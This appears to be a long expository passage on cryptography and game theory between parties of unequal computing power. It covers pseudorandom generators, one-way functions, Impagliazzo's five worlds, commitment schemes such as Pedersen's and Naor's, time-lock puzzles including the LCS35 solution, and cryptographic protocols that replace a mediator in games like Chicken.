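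This kind of generator works only if the agent knows roughly how much time its opponent has, since the agent must choose a generator that takes longer than that. A cryptographic generator works against every polynomial-time opponent, so the agent can choose it without knowing the opponent's time limit.

A weaker agent therefore needs a cryptographic generator. It doesn't have time to run the slow generator, and a faster predictor could try all the seeds. In the example, a player limited to n^4 = 10^12 steps can't try 10^18 seeds, but a player allowed n^7 steps can run every seed for the full thousand rounds. The slow player in Budinich and Fortnow's theorem uses n^δ random bits and relies on one-way functions. It also needs enough time to run its generator, which in their construction applies a one-way permutation about n² times.

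The laptop agent facing a predictor with a trillion times its computing power is in the slow player's position. The predictor could hide from the laptop by using the slow generator, even if one-way functions did not exist.

### How much an efficient predictor can win

Hubáček and colleagues proved that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient predictor can gain a noticeable edge over an agent short of random bits in every two-player zero-sum game where no single move is always at least as good as the others.

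"Noticeable" only means at least 1/n^c for some fixed power c, which can be very small. In their proof, the predictor plays its safe equilibrium strategy until a learning algorithm announces a forecast of the agent's next move. It exploits the forecast in that one round and then goes back to playing safe. In matching pennies it can't expect to gain more than one point this way over the whole game. In a thousand rounds that is at most 0.001 a round, compared with 0.872 for the unlimited predictor facing a 128-bit seed. (Budinich and Fortnow's proof credits the predictor with an edge in every round, but a sequence that fails the next-bit test may be predictable in only some rounds.)

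Hubáček and colleagues left open, even for matching pennies, whether an efficient predictor could win a fixed amount per round, as an unlimited one can. No later paper appears to answer the question as they posed it, but a newer learning algorithm, developed from the one they used, seems to settle part of it.

Naor and Rothblum, in *Learning to Impersonate*, described that earlier algorithm using an example in which Alice and Bob share a secret key, which Alice uses to check that she is talking to Bob. Eve knows Bob's program but not the key, and she wants to watch the conversation until she can convincingly produce Bob's next message. Bob may change his behaviour after every message, so the paper calls the problem learning an adaptively changing distribution. In matching pennies, Bob is the agent, Eve is the predictor and the key is the seed.

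Eve's method resembles the majority vote. Before each message, she checks whether nearly all the plausible keys lead to about the same forecast. If so, she uses that forecast. Otherwise, she can expect to learn something about the key from the next message. The key contains limited information, so this can happen only a limited number of times. For an s-bit key, Eve needs at most on the order of s/(ε²δ²) messages to come within ε of the right distribution with probability 1 − δ. She may need exponential time, because she has to consider all the keys. Naor and Rothblum then proved that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

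Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, showed that Eve doesn't need to know Bob's program to decide when to make her forecast. Naor and Rothblum had believed that she did, because Bob might send a fixed message for a long time before he first used the key. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner instead chooses the round for its forecast at random. If one-way functions don't exist, it succeeds in all but a fraction δ of the rounds, and it needs only on the order of s/(ε²δ) rounds.

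This learner works in most rounds, so a predictor could use it throughout the game. Suppose an agent's moves depend only on its seed, and ε and δ are both 0.1. If the game is long enough compared with the seed, the forecasts are good in 90% of the rounds, and a good forecast gives the right move at least 90% of the time. The predictor is then right in at least 81% of all rounds and wins at least 0.62 per round. So without one-way functions, it seems such an agent would lose a fixed amount per round even to an efficient predictor.

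This argument doesn't work as it stands for an agent that reacts to the predictor's moves. The learner needs more time than the process it is learning. If the agent reacts to the learner's forecasts, that process includes the learner, so the learner would need more time than it takes, which is impossible. The question still looks open for such agents.

### Predicting an unknown program

Hirahara and Nanashima's learner can work without the agent's program because of an idea that Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin called universal extrapolation. They suggested it in 1990 but didn't publish the details. The idea builds on a theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

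If a general-purpose computer runs random bits as a program for t steps, each possible output has some probability, and outputs with short, fast programs are more likely than others. To predict the agent's next moves, the predictor considers the outputs that begin with the agent's moves so far and works out how they usually continue.

The forecasts become good because the agent's own program is among the candidates. If that program is d bits long, a string of random bits has about a 1/2^d chance of beginning with it. The extrapolator therefore gives the agent's actual moves at least about 1/2^d times the probability that someone who knew the program would. Its extra surprise over the whole game is then at most about d bits, however long the game lasts. If the program and seed together take 10,000 bits, the extra surprise over a million rounds averages at most about 0.01 bits a round, so keeping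 the program secret can only delay such a predictor.

Solomonoff's version has no time limit, so no computer can carry it out. A time limit makes the calculation possible, but the obvious method runs all 2^t random inputs. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that an efficient algorithm can approximate the result if one-way functions don't exist. Turning a random input into an output is easy, and without one-way functions it is also easy to reverse. The predictor can then work backwards from the recorded moves to a typical program that would have produced them, and run that program forward.

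One kind of secret, a computationally deep one, could slow their algorithm down. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the secret's computational depth, which is roughly how much shorter the secret's description becomes when the time limit is lifted. But an efficient procedure almost never produces a deep secret, even with random bits, so an agent looking for one would need much more time than the predictor. Hirahara and Nanashima drew this conclusion explicitly for Bloom filters, which are compact records of a set that occasionally report a member that isn't there. Without one-way functions, building a useful Bloom filter whose errors an attacker couldn't find would take more than polynomially more time than the attacker uses.

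### Prediction and compression

Universal extrapolation favours sequences with short descriptions. This helps explain Liu and Pass's equivalence between one-way functions and the hardness of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest fast program that outputs a string. A thousand moves generated from a 128-bit seed have a short description, consisting of the seed and the generator's program, while a thousand fair coin tosses almost never have one much shorter than 1,000 bits. An efficient method for finding the length of any string's shortest fast description would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, so pseudorandom generators could not exist.

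The theorem is harder to prove than this suggests, because it concerns methods that work for most strings, and a generator's outputs are so rare among all strings that such a method might be wrong about all of them. According to Quanta Magazine, Liu and Pass also described a specific function that is one-way if any function is, but it is too complicated to use in practice.

Impagliazzo and Levin stated a similar equivalence in 1990. Hirahara and Nanashima, who supplied a proof in 2023, wrote that researchers had overlooked the result because the original paper omitted one. The 1990 version measures difficulty on strings from any efficient random source, while Liu and Pass need only strings of fair coin tosses.

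Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, obtained a stronger predictor from the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm computes time-bounded complexity for most strings and reports failure on the rest instead of giving a wrong answer. Under this assumption, a predictor running in time polynomial in t can extrapolate the output of every program that runs in t steps, at almost all positions. This covers every seed, so a computationally deep seed would no longer protect the agent.

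They also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that an efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a source to any fixed accuracy if and only if an efficient method can compress the source block by block, using the earlier blocks to describe each new one. They constructed a single family of algorithms that predicts every source of this kind. In principle, a predictor that uses this family therefore matches any efficient method that a more ingenious reasoner might discover, up to a fixed accuracy and polynomial extra time. That extra time could be enormous, and Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledged that the algorithms may be too slow for practical use. No efficient algorithm, including these, can predict the output of a true pseudorandom generator.

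### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In a 1995 essay on average-case complexity, Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, given what mathematicians have proved so far. He distinguished them using a contest between the young Carl Friedrich Gauss and his schoolteacher, Büttner. In the well-known story, Büttner tells the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss finds the answer almost at once. Impagliazzo imagined Büttner trying to take revenge by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. To embarrass Gauss, Büttner must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

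Büttner is the weaker reasoner, and his problem is much like the agent's. An agent that generates its moves from a seed already knows the seed, but its opponent has to work it out from the moves.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something nearly as useful is true. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Büttner could demonstrate to the class, so Büttner can't win. In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are difficult to find, and Büttner would need about as long to find one as Gauss would need to solve it. A short seed doesn't protect a weaker agent in either world.

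In Pessiland, the strangest of the five worlds, Büttner can easily set problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either. Hard problems are plentiful there, but one-way functions don't exist. The agent can't use the hard problems because it can't generate them together with their solutions. Nobody has shown that we don't live in Pessiland. In their 2023 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima suggested renaming it "Learnabilica", because their learner would make weather forecasts extremely precise and recommendation systems highly effective there.

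In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. Büttner can choose an answer first and compute a problem from it, so whenever he likes he can set a problem that he can answer and Gauss can't. In Cryptomania, public-key encryption exists as well. Büttner and a favourite pupil can talk in front of the whole class and agree on a problem that both of them can answer but Gauss can't, even though he hears every word.

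A weaker agent can therefore stay unpredictable using only a short seed in Minicrypt and Cryptomania, but in the other three worlds it needs fresh random bits in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent with more time than its predictor might stay unpredictable in any of the five worlds, because the slow generator depends on a different assumption that could hold in all of them.

The difference between Minicrypt and Cryptomania matters when two agents want to share a secret. In Minicrypt, agents can encrypt their messages and coordinate in front of a stronger observer only if they have already exchanged a key in private, because they can't set up a secure key while the observer listens. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich gave strong evidence that one-way functions alone are not enough for secure key agreement. They showed that a proof using a one-way function purely as a black box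 could not establish secure key agreement unless it also settled P versus NP.

The lack of public-key encryption can even help an agent that wants to hide. Krzysztof Pietrzak considered two keyed functions that look random to an observer who must choose all its inputs in advance, and fed the output of one into the other. He proved that if two parties cannot agree on a secret key in public, the combination offers some protection against an observer who chooses its second input after seeing the first output. Such key agreement is impossible in Minicrypt, so agents there get the extra protection.

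An agent needs a weaker hardness assumption to keep its own moves unpredictable than to share a secret with a stranger. Even if someone found an efficient way to break every public-key scheme, the agent's moves could remain as hard to predict as before.

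## Commitment schemes between parties of unequal power

Matching pennies requires both players to reveal their choices at the same time. Over the telephone, somebody has to go first, and whoever goes second can always win. A commitment scheme lets the first player send a choice in sealed form and open it later. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares this to writing a bit on paper, padlocking it in a box and giving the box to the receiver. The sender later reveals the bit by handing over the key. A scheme is hiding if the receiver can't tell what is in the box before getting the key. It is binding if the sender can't change the contents after giving the box away.

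A cryptographic commitment fixes only a message, whereas game theorists use "commitment" for an act that fixes what a player will do later, such as an army burning the bridge behind it. A general who cryptographically commits to the message "attack" can still stay in camp, and opening the commitment will prove only what he wrote. It would constrain his conduct if somebody punished him for not doing what he wrote, but the cryptography doesn't provide that punishment or even force him to open the message.

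### Coin flipping by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum 1981), Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Neither trusts the other to toss it and report the result honestly.

In Blum's solution, Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, to get a number n. Alice picks a random number x below n, squares it, and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by n. Four numbers below n give that remainder when squared and divided by n. Each has a Jacobi symbol, a label of +1 or −1 that anyone can compute quickly, and two of the four are labelled +1 and the other two −1. Bob guesses the label of Alice's number. Alice then reveals x, Bob checks that it gives the remainder she sent, and the coin counts as heads if he guessed right.

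If n = 7 × 11 = 77 and Alice picks 9, she sends 4, the remainder when 9² = 81 is divided by 77. The numbers below 77 whose squares leave the same remainder are 2, 9, 68 and 75. The label is +1 for 9 and 68, and −1 for 2 and 75. Bob can work out all four numbers, but he can't determine which one Alice picked, however much computing power he has.

If Bob correctly guesses +1, Alice would like to claim that she picked 2. But anyone who knows both 9 and 2 can factor n, since 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11 are its factors. For larger n, the difference between two such numbers shares a factor with n, which a fast procedure can extract. So Alice can cheat only if she can factor n. Blum assumed that 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers working in parallel could not factor a 160-digit n within five years.

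The protocol therefore protects Alice against a Bob with unlimited computing power, but protects Bob only against an Alice who can't factor n.

Alice also learns the result before Bob does, so she could hang up when she loses. Blum dealt with this by having the players sign their messages and giving a judge the power to make them finish. He specified the judge's procedure so exactly that a computer could carry it out, but somebody still has to enforce the verdict.

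Damgård and Nielsen describe a version of coin tossing that works with any commitment scheme. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob replies with a random bit of his own, and Alice opens her commitment. The toss is heads if the two bits match. If the scheme is hiding and binding and one player chooses at random, the other can't bias a completed toss.

### Sealing one of two words

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a digest of fixed length, and its designers try to make it infeasible to find two messages with the same digest. Suppose the general commits to his plan by sending the digest of either "attack" or "hold". He is bound, because he can't find another message with that digest. But the digest doesn't hide his plan, because the receiver can compute the digests of both words and see which one matches.

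The general can fix this by adding a long random string to the word, sending the digest of the two together, and revealing both when he opens the commitment. With a 128-bit string, the receiver would have to try up to 2^129 combinations. Damgård and Nielsen note that every commitment scheme needs such random choices.

The lengths of the string and the digest determine which side is safe from an opponent with unlimited computing power. An ideal hash function that assigns every digest at random illustrates this.

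With a 128-bit string and a 384-bit digest, a receiver with unlimited time can learn the word by trying every combination of word and string, because almost certainly only one matches the digest. The sender is still bound to that word, even with unlimited time. There are 2^256 ways to pair a string for "attack" with a string for "hold", and each pair has the same digest with probability 1/2^384, so the chance that any pair shares a digest is at most 1/2^128.

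Suppose a sender commits to "attack" or "hold" by appending a random 512-bit string to the word and sending the receiver a 256-bit digest of the result. For either word, about 2^256 strings produce any given digest, so even a receiver with unlimited time learns almost nothing about which word the sender chose. But a sender with unlimited time can find a string that produces the same digest with the other word, so binding depends on how hard that search is.

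### Why one side has to rely on hardness

Damgård and Nielsen give a short proof that no choice of lengths protects both sides against unlimited computing power. Suppose the sender has committed to 0. Either some random input would have produced the same commitment for 1, or none would.

When a sender commits to 0, there may or may not be a random input that would produce the same commitment for 1. If there is none, a receiver with unlimited time can try every input and conclude that the bit is 0, so the scheme isn't hiding. If such an input exists, a sender with unlimited time can find it by the same search and open the commitment as 1, which means the scheme isn't binding.

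The argument covers any two-party protocol, with any number of messages, in which each party sees everything the other sends. A noisy channel or a network of several players breaks that condition, and then both guarantees are possible at once. Quantum communication also breaks it, but other proofs show that quantum communication alone doesn't make both guarantees possible.

### Choosing a scheme for unequal parties

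A weaker sender should use a statistically hiding scheme. The stronger receiver then can't read the message, whatever it computes or discovers, and binding has to hold only against the weaker sender. A stronger sender should use a statistically binding scheme, because hiding then has to hold only against the weaker receiver.

The laptop agent gains a lot from a statistically hiding commitment because the hardness assumption has to hold only against the laptop, whereas playing pennies from a short seed requires an assumption that holds against a predictor with a trillion times the laptop's computing power. But the agent needs fresh random bits for every commitment. If it takes them from a pseudorandom generator, the message is only as well hidden as the generator's output.

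Statistical hiding also has an advantage over time, because a receiver can store a computationally hidden message and read it years later with better hardware or a better method. Binding, by contrast, matters only until the sender opens the commitment, provided both sides keep a reliable record of the opening. Blum set a five-year limit on lawsuits partly because Alice might eventually learn the factors of n and deceive the judge. He noted that the limit is unnecessary if she signs the message that reveals her numbers.

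The weaker party may not stay weak, however. It can rent hardware, ask another powerful system for help, or copy a method that a stronger reasoner discovered, since a method that is very hard to find may take little compute to run. A weaker sender that gets such help can change its message after committing to it, which harms the stronger receiver. The receiver should therefore insist on a problem too hard for the sender's most capable possible ally.

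Who sets up the scheme also matters. In Blum's protocol Bob has to choose n, because Alice could cheat if she knew its factors. But Bob might choose an n for which all the numbers with the same square also have the same label. Since he knows the factors, he could then find one of those numbers, compute its label and win every toss.

Alice can test for this without factoring anything. Bob sends her 80 squares, she replies with 80 random labels, and for each square Bob must return a number with the label she asked for. If n is bad, only one label is possible for each square, so Bob passes with probability 1/2^80. The test lets a weak party check the work of a much stronger one using only easy calculations and coin tosses.

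### Pedersen's scheme

Torben Pedersen's scheme suits a weaker sender. It uses two public numbers, g and h, and does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. To commit to a message m, the sender picks a random r and sends

C = g^m × h^r.

To open the commitment, the sender reveals m and r.

A small example uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3, each of which has 11 different powers. Both m and r run from 0 to 10. Alice commits to the message 1 with r = 2, which gives 2 × 9 = 18. A receiver who tries every combination will find that the message 0 with r = 9 also gives 18. Each of the 11 possible messages gives 18 with exactly one value of r. Since Alice chose r at random, every message remains as likely as it was before the receiver saw 18, just as with the one-time pad.

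If Alice found both openings, she would know that 2 × 3^2 and 3^9 leave the same remainder, and therefore that 3^7 leaves a remainder of 2. That makes 7 the discrete logarithm of 2 to the base 3, so with large numbers Alice could cheat only by solving the discrete logarithm problem. TU Graz's lecture slides on the scheme list binding as dependent on that problem and hiding as unconditional.

The slides also cover who can generate the public numbers. A sender who chose h as a known power of g could open any commitment as any message, so the sender mustn't choose it alone. A receiver who chose h = 1 would get C = g^m and could find the message by trying likely ones. So the sender has to check that h isn't 1 and that the set of powers has prime size. Both checks are quick.

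Pedersen's scheme requires little enough computation for a weak machine to run. According to *Efficient Commitment Schemes with Bounded Sender and Unbounded Receiver*, an earlier scheme needed one modular exponentiation (raising a number to a large power and taking the remainder) for every bit of the message. Pedersen's needs two exponentiations for a whole message about as long as the prime.

### Naor's scheme

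Moni Naor's scheme suits a sender who is stronger than the receiver, and needs only a pseudorandom generator. For example, the generator G could turn a 128-bit seed into 384 bits.

1. The receiver tosses 384 coins and sends the results, R.
2. The sender picks a random seed s. To commit to 0, it sends G(s). To commit to 1, it sends G(s) with every bit flipped where R has a 1.
3. To open the commitment, the sender reveals s.

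An efficient receiver can't tell G(s) from a string of coin tosses. Flipping a fixed set of bits in such a string gives another string of coin tosses, so commitments to 1 look equally random.

To cheat, the sender needs two seeds whose outputs differ in exactly the places where R has a 1. There are at most 2^256 pairs of seeds, and each pair works for only one of the 2^384 possible values of R. The chance that the receiver's R allows cheating is therefore at most 1/2^128, even if the sender has unlimited computing power.

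The weaker party, the receiver, makes the only choice that binding depends on, and needs only coin flips to choose R. The sender doesn't have to check R, because a bad choice harms only the receiver. For example, if the receiver sent all zeros, commitments to 0 and 1 would be identical.

### Statistical hiding from any one-way function

Any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, and therefore Naor's scheme. It took longer to establish that any one-way function also yields a statistically hiding scheme. Naor, Rafail Ostrovsky, Ramarathnam Venkatesan and Moti Yung raised the question in 1992, and Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) proved the result in *Statistically hiding commitments and statistical zero-knowledge arguments from any one-way function*.

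These schemes are harder to build because every commitment must have openings to both bits, but an efficient sender must not be able to find more than one. Haitner and Reingold (2006), in *Statistically-Hiding Commitment from Any One-Way Function*, started from a weaker scheme, the two-phase commitment. The sender makes two statistically hidden commitments in turn, and the scheme guarantees only that an efficient sender can't cheat on both. They then used universal one-way hash functions to make the scheme fully binding. With these functions, a sender that must choose an input before seeing the function can't then find a second input with the same digest.

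These constructions need many messages back and forth. *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* (Haitner, Hoch and colleagues, 2015) proves that if a scheme uses a one-way permutation only as a black box, the number of rounds must grow almost in proportion to the security parameter, which plays the role of key length. *Distributional Collision Resistance Beyond One-Way Functions* (2021) shows that a constant number of rounds is enough if there are hash functions for which nobody can efficiently produce a random pair of inputs with the same digest.

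A laptop would therefore use something like Pedersen's scheme in practice. In theory, though, a weaker sender can hide a message from a receiver with unlimited computing power even in Minicrypt, where public-key encryption doesn't exist.

### Time-lock puzzles

All these commitments stay closed until the sender opens them. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted messages that anyone could open, but only after a set time. One of their examples was an auction in which bids stay sealed until the bidding closes.

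"Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto" first considers encrypting the message with a key short enough for one computer to find in the time allowed. This fails when the parties are unequal, because a party with N computers can split up the keys and finish N times as fast. The paper's own puzzle requires a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The solver starts with 2 and repeatedly squares the number and takes the remainder after dividing by n. After t repetitions, the result unlocks the message.

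The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut. Suppose n = 11 × 23 = 253 and t = 10. Starting from 2, the solver squares ten times modulo 253 and gets 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The answer, 71, is the remainder when 2 raised to the power 2^10 is divided by 253. Anyone who knows the factors of n can replace the exponent 2^10 with its remainder after division by 10 × 22 = 220, which is 144, because 2^144 also leaves a remainder of 71. This saves no work with such small numbers. But with a 2,048-bit n, the reduced exponent never has more than 2,048 bits, so the setter needs a few thousand multiplications even if the solver needs trillions.

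Nobody has published a way to spread the squarings over many machines, although each squaring can be parallelized a little. A trillion extra processors would therefore help a predictor little, but a processor that squares faster would open the puzzle earlier. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner thought this variation in processor speed was tolerable because consumer hardware was within a small constant factor of what intelligence agencies could get. A predictor that could factor n would have the setter's shortcut and could open the puzzle almost at once.

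### The LCS35 puzzle

In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, with a time capsule to be opened when somebody solved it. He intended it to take 35 years to solve. The puzzle, LCS35, required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 2,048-bit n.

Rivest, in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, explained how he chose 80 trillion squarings for the puzzle. He estimated that a computer in 1999 could do 3,000 squarings a second, or about 95 billion a year. He expected speeds to rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that. At those rates, the yearly totals add up to 71 trillion squarings by the start of 2034 and 77 trillion by the end of it, which is consistent with his choice. At the 1999 speed, the puzzle would have taken about 840 years.

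Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, put Fabrot's computing time at three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. Fabrot used an ordinary desktop processor and, according to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, only one of its cores.

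Rivest described his estimate as within a factor of two, while Jane Street's *Really Low Latency Multipliers and Cryptographic Puzzles* describes it as off by a factor of ten. The first figure refers to how long the puzzle lasted, which was 20 years instead of 35, and the second to computing speed. Based on Rivest's figure for the computing time, Fabrot's machine averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, some 260 times the 1999 speed. Rivest's growth rates imply only about 20 times for those years, so he underestimated the speed by a factor of about 13. The puzzle still lasted 20 years largely because Fabrot didn't start until about the beginning of 2016.

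The team Cryptophage finished on 10 May 2019 after two months. It used a faster squaring method and an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for a particular task. These made it roughly 20 times as fast as Fabrot, without any new mathematics for skipping squarings. In the auction, a bid that took Fabrot's computer 24 hours to open would have taken Cryptophage's hardware a little over an hour, so a bidder with that hardware could have read every rival's bid before the bidding closed.

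Such hardware is also easy to rent. According to Jane Street, Amazon charged less than $3 an hour for the use of a $5,000 FPGA card, so two months on one card would cost under $4,500.

ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that Rivest's replacement puzzle uses a 3,072-bit n and 2^56 squarings. That is about 900 times as many as before. At Cryptophage's speed they would take about 150 years, even if the longer n didn't slow each one down. Yet MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) says only that the puzzle should last at least 15 years, which allows for another tenfold gain in speed.

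### Timed commitments

In 2000 Dan Boneh and Moni Naor introduced timed commitments. The sender can open the commitment at any time, but if it refuses, the receiver can force it open by computing a long series of squarings. The sender proves at the start, without revealing the message, that this will work. A player who loses a coin toss therefore can't escape the result by hanging up, and no judge is needed.

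The message stays hidden only for as long as the squarings take, so the sender has to plan for the fastest receiver it might face. Suppose Bob must reply within a minute, and Alice thinks he might square a thousand times as fast as her laptop. She needs a lock that would take her laptop at least a thousand minutes, or about 17 hours. If Bob has only a laptop like hers and Alice hangs up, he must wait those 17 hours to learn the result.

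Rivest, Shamir and Wagner recommended trusted agents instead of puzzles when the exact time matters. Each agent publishes a new secret at regular intervals, and the sender splits the message's key into shares that are readable only after the agents publish their secrets for the chosen date. The sender chooses how many shares are needed to recover the key. If it takes three out of five, the message can still be opened if two agents disappear, and it stays sealed if two are corrupt. A faster computer doesn't bring the date forward, but a stronger reasoner could open the message early by breaking the encryption or, in that example, by persuading three agents to cheat.

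## Equilibria that depend on players' limited computation

A trusted third party can privately advise each of two players on how to play, and players who follow such advice sometimes do better than they could by themselves. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, showed that two players can get the same benefit without the third party, through an encrypted conversation, if neither can break the encryption. Players with unlimited computing power could break it, so in this case limited computation leaves both players better off.

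### A mediator in the game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, each player either dares or chickens out. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B chickens out | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A chickens out | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both chicken out, each could gain by daring, so this outcome isn't stable. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other chickens out. In the third, each player tosses its own fair coin to decide whether to dare, and both average only 2.5 because they crash a quarter of the time. A single public coin toss to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average.

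A mediator can improve on this. It picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only that player's own move. If both obey, each averages (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3. If the mediator tells A to dare, A knows that B will chicken out, and A gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. If it tells A to chicken out, B is equally likely to dare or chicken out. A then expects 2.5 whether it obeys or dares, so it has no reason to disobey. This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

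The scheme needs each player's advice to stay private. Suppose that A can read B's advice as well as its own:

| Advice to A and B | Payoffs if both obey | Payoffs if A reads B's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken out, chicken out | 4, 4 | 5, 1 |
| Chicken out, dare | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Dare, chicken out | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Average | 3.33, 3.33 | 3.67, 2.33 |

A changes its move only when the mediator tells both players to chicken out. On average, A gains a third of a point and B loses a whole point. B can't do better by disobeying, even if it knows what A is doing, because A now dares whenever B is told to chicken out, and daring back would cause a crash. The advice has become a public coin toss that A wins two times out of three. B would do better to refuse the conversation and propose a fair toss worth 3.

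Imre Bárány proved that two players with unlimited computing power who talk before they play can reach only such mixtures of Nash equilibria. With four or more players, the others can help two of them hide information from each other without cryptography.

### An encrypted conversation

To replace the mediator, Dodis and colleagues give the two players different roles, the Preparer and the Chooser.

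1. The Preparer puts the three pairs of moves in a random order, encrypts each move separately with its own public key, and sends the list.
2. The Chooser picks a pair at random. It turns the Preparer's encrypted move from that pair into a fresh encryption of the same move, which it can do without reading it, and sends this back.
3. The Preparer decrypts the move and learns what to play. It can't tell which pair the move came from.
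4. The Preparer reveals the Chooser's move in every pair, and the Chooser reads the one in the pair it picked.

Along the way, each player uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets. A player who catches the other cheating can dare, which limits the cheater's payoff to 1. Following even the worse piece of advice is worth 2.5, so a player gains nothing by cheating if the other is likely to notice.

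The result is a computational Nash equilibrium, in which both strategies are efficient and no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficient strategy.

The protocol hides the Chooser's advice even from a Preparer with unlimited computing power, but it hides the Preparer's advice only from a Chooser who can't break the encryption. Dodis and colleagues assumed that both players were limited. If only one is, this asymmetry suggests that the stronger player should be the Preparer, as long as the proof that it prepared the list honestly holds against a prover that powerful. If the stronger player is the Chooser, it can read the Preparer's advice and gain the extra third of a point.

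In Chicken, the threat to punish a cheat is credible because daring is the best reply to a player who is about to chicken out. In other games, punishing the cheat may also hurt the punisher, who might then not carry out the threat. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a version of the protocol that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria. But Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

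### Sealed advice and public advice

In Pavel Hubáček and Sunoo Park's cryptographically blinded games, both the advice and the moves are encrypted, so a player can follow its advice without knowing what it is. This allows the use of coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player must decide whether to obey before seeing the advice. Blinding adds nothing in Chicken, which has only two moves. A player who decides in advance always to dare departs from its advice only when that advice is to chicken out, and a player who sees the advice could do the same. Blinding can help in games with three or more moves.

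A player that can decrypt its own advice can't use this arrangement. Others would expect it to read the advice and disobey whenever that benefited it, so its extra computing power could leave everyone worse off, including itself.

Hubáček and Yeo's 2026 conference paper, *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, avoids private advice. Both players pay a deposit to a smart contract, a publicly visible program that runs on a blockchain. The contract announces moves for both players, they play, and each then reports whether the other obeyed. A player loses its deposit if the other reports a violation. In Chicken, the contract could always tell both players to chicken out. By the paper's formula, each deposit would be 2, so a player who dared would get 5 and lose 2, ending with 3 instead of the 4 it would get by obeying.

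This scheme has no secret advice for a stronger player to read, and each player gets 4 instead of 10/3. However, both players have to report simultaneously, which is difficult to arrange in practice, so Hubáček and Yeo also give a version that seals the reports with encryption and time-lock puzzles. A player that could solve the puzzle early would see the other's report before sending its own.

### Coordinating a punishment in secret

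Threats matter even more when players repeat a game indefinitely. According to the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. They agree on a sequence of moves, and if anyone departs from it, the rest punish that player from then on.

Repeated games have so many equilibria that it is easy to compute one when there are two players. Researchers hoped the same would be true with three or more, but in 2010 Borgs and co-authors found evidence that it isn't. They showed how to turn any one-shot game into a repeated game with one extra player, so that a method for finding approximate equilibria of the repeated game would also find them for the original. Finding equilibria of one-shot games is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take as a sign that no efficient algorithm exists.

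Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accepted this proof but challenged its conclusion. They argued that if limited computing power is why we care about computing equilibria efficiently, we should also count only the deviations that players with such limits could carry out. They restricted deviations this way, let players remember earlier rounds, and assumed that public-key encryption exists. An efficient algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium, because the punishing players can use encryption to coordinate in secret.

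A game with two doors shows why secrecy helps. In every round, a target and two guards each choose a door, and the target pays a fine of 1 if both guards choose the same door as the target. Guards who toss separate fair coins collect 0.25 a round on average, and no other way of choosing independently guarantees them more. If they choose the left door with probabilities a and b, the chance of a fine is ab at the left door and (1 − a)(1 − b) at the right. The target can pick the door with the lower chance, which is never above 0.25. But guards who share one secret coin toss and go to the same door collect 0.5 a round on average.

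The guards have no private channel, so they have to share their secret while the target watches. In the strategy of Halpern and colleagues, the guards communicate through their moves, choosing the left door to send a 0 and the right door to send a 1.

1. Each guard creates a pair of keys and spells out the public key in its moves.
2. One guard picks a random seed, encrypts it with the other's public key, and spells out the ciphertext.
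3. In every later round, both guards apply a pseudorandom function to the seed and the round number, and the result tells them which door to choose.

A target that can't break the encryption loses almost exactly 0.5 a round. One that can decrypt the seed knows where the guards will go, uses the other door and loses nothing. Against that target, the guards would do better with separate coin tosses, which make it lose 0.25 a round however much it can compute. Suppose the guards want the target to keep to an arrangement in which it loses 0.4 a round. A patient target that can't decrypt the seed would find this worthwhile if the alternative were facing guards who use the secret seed, but not if they used separate coin tosses.

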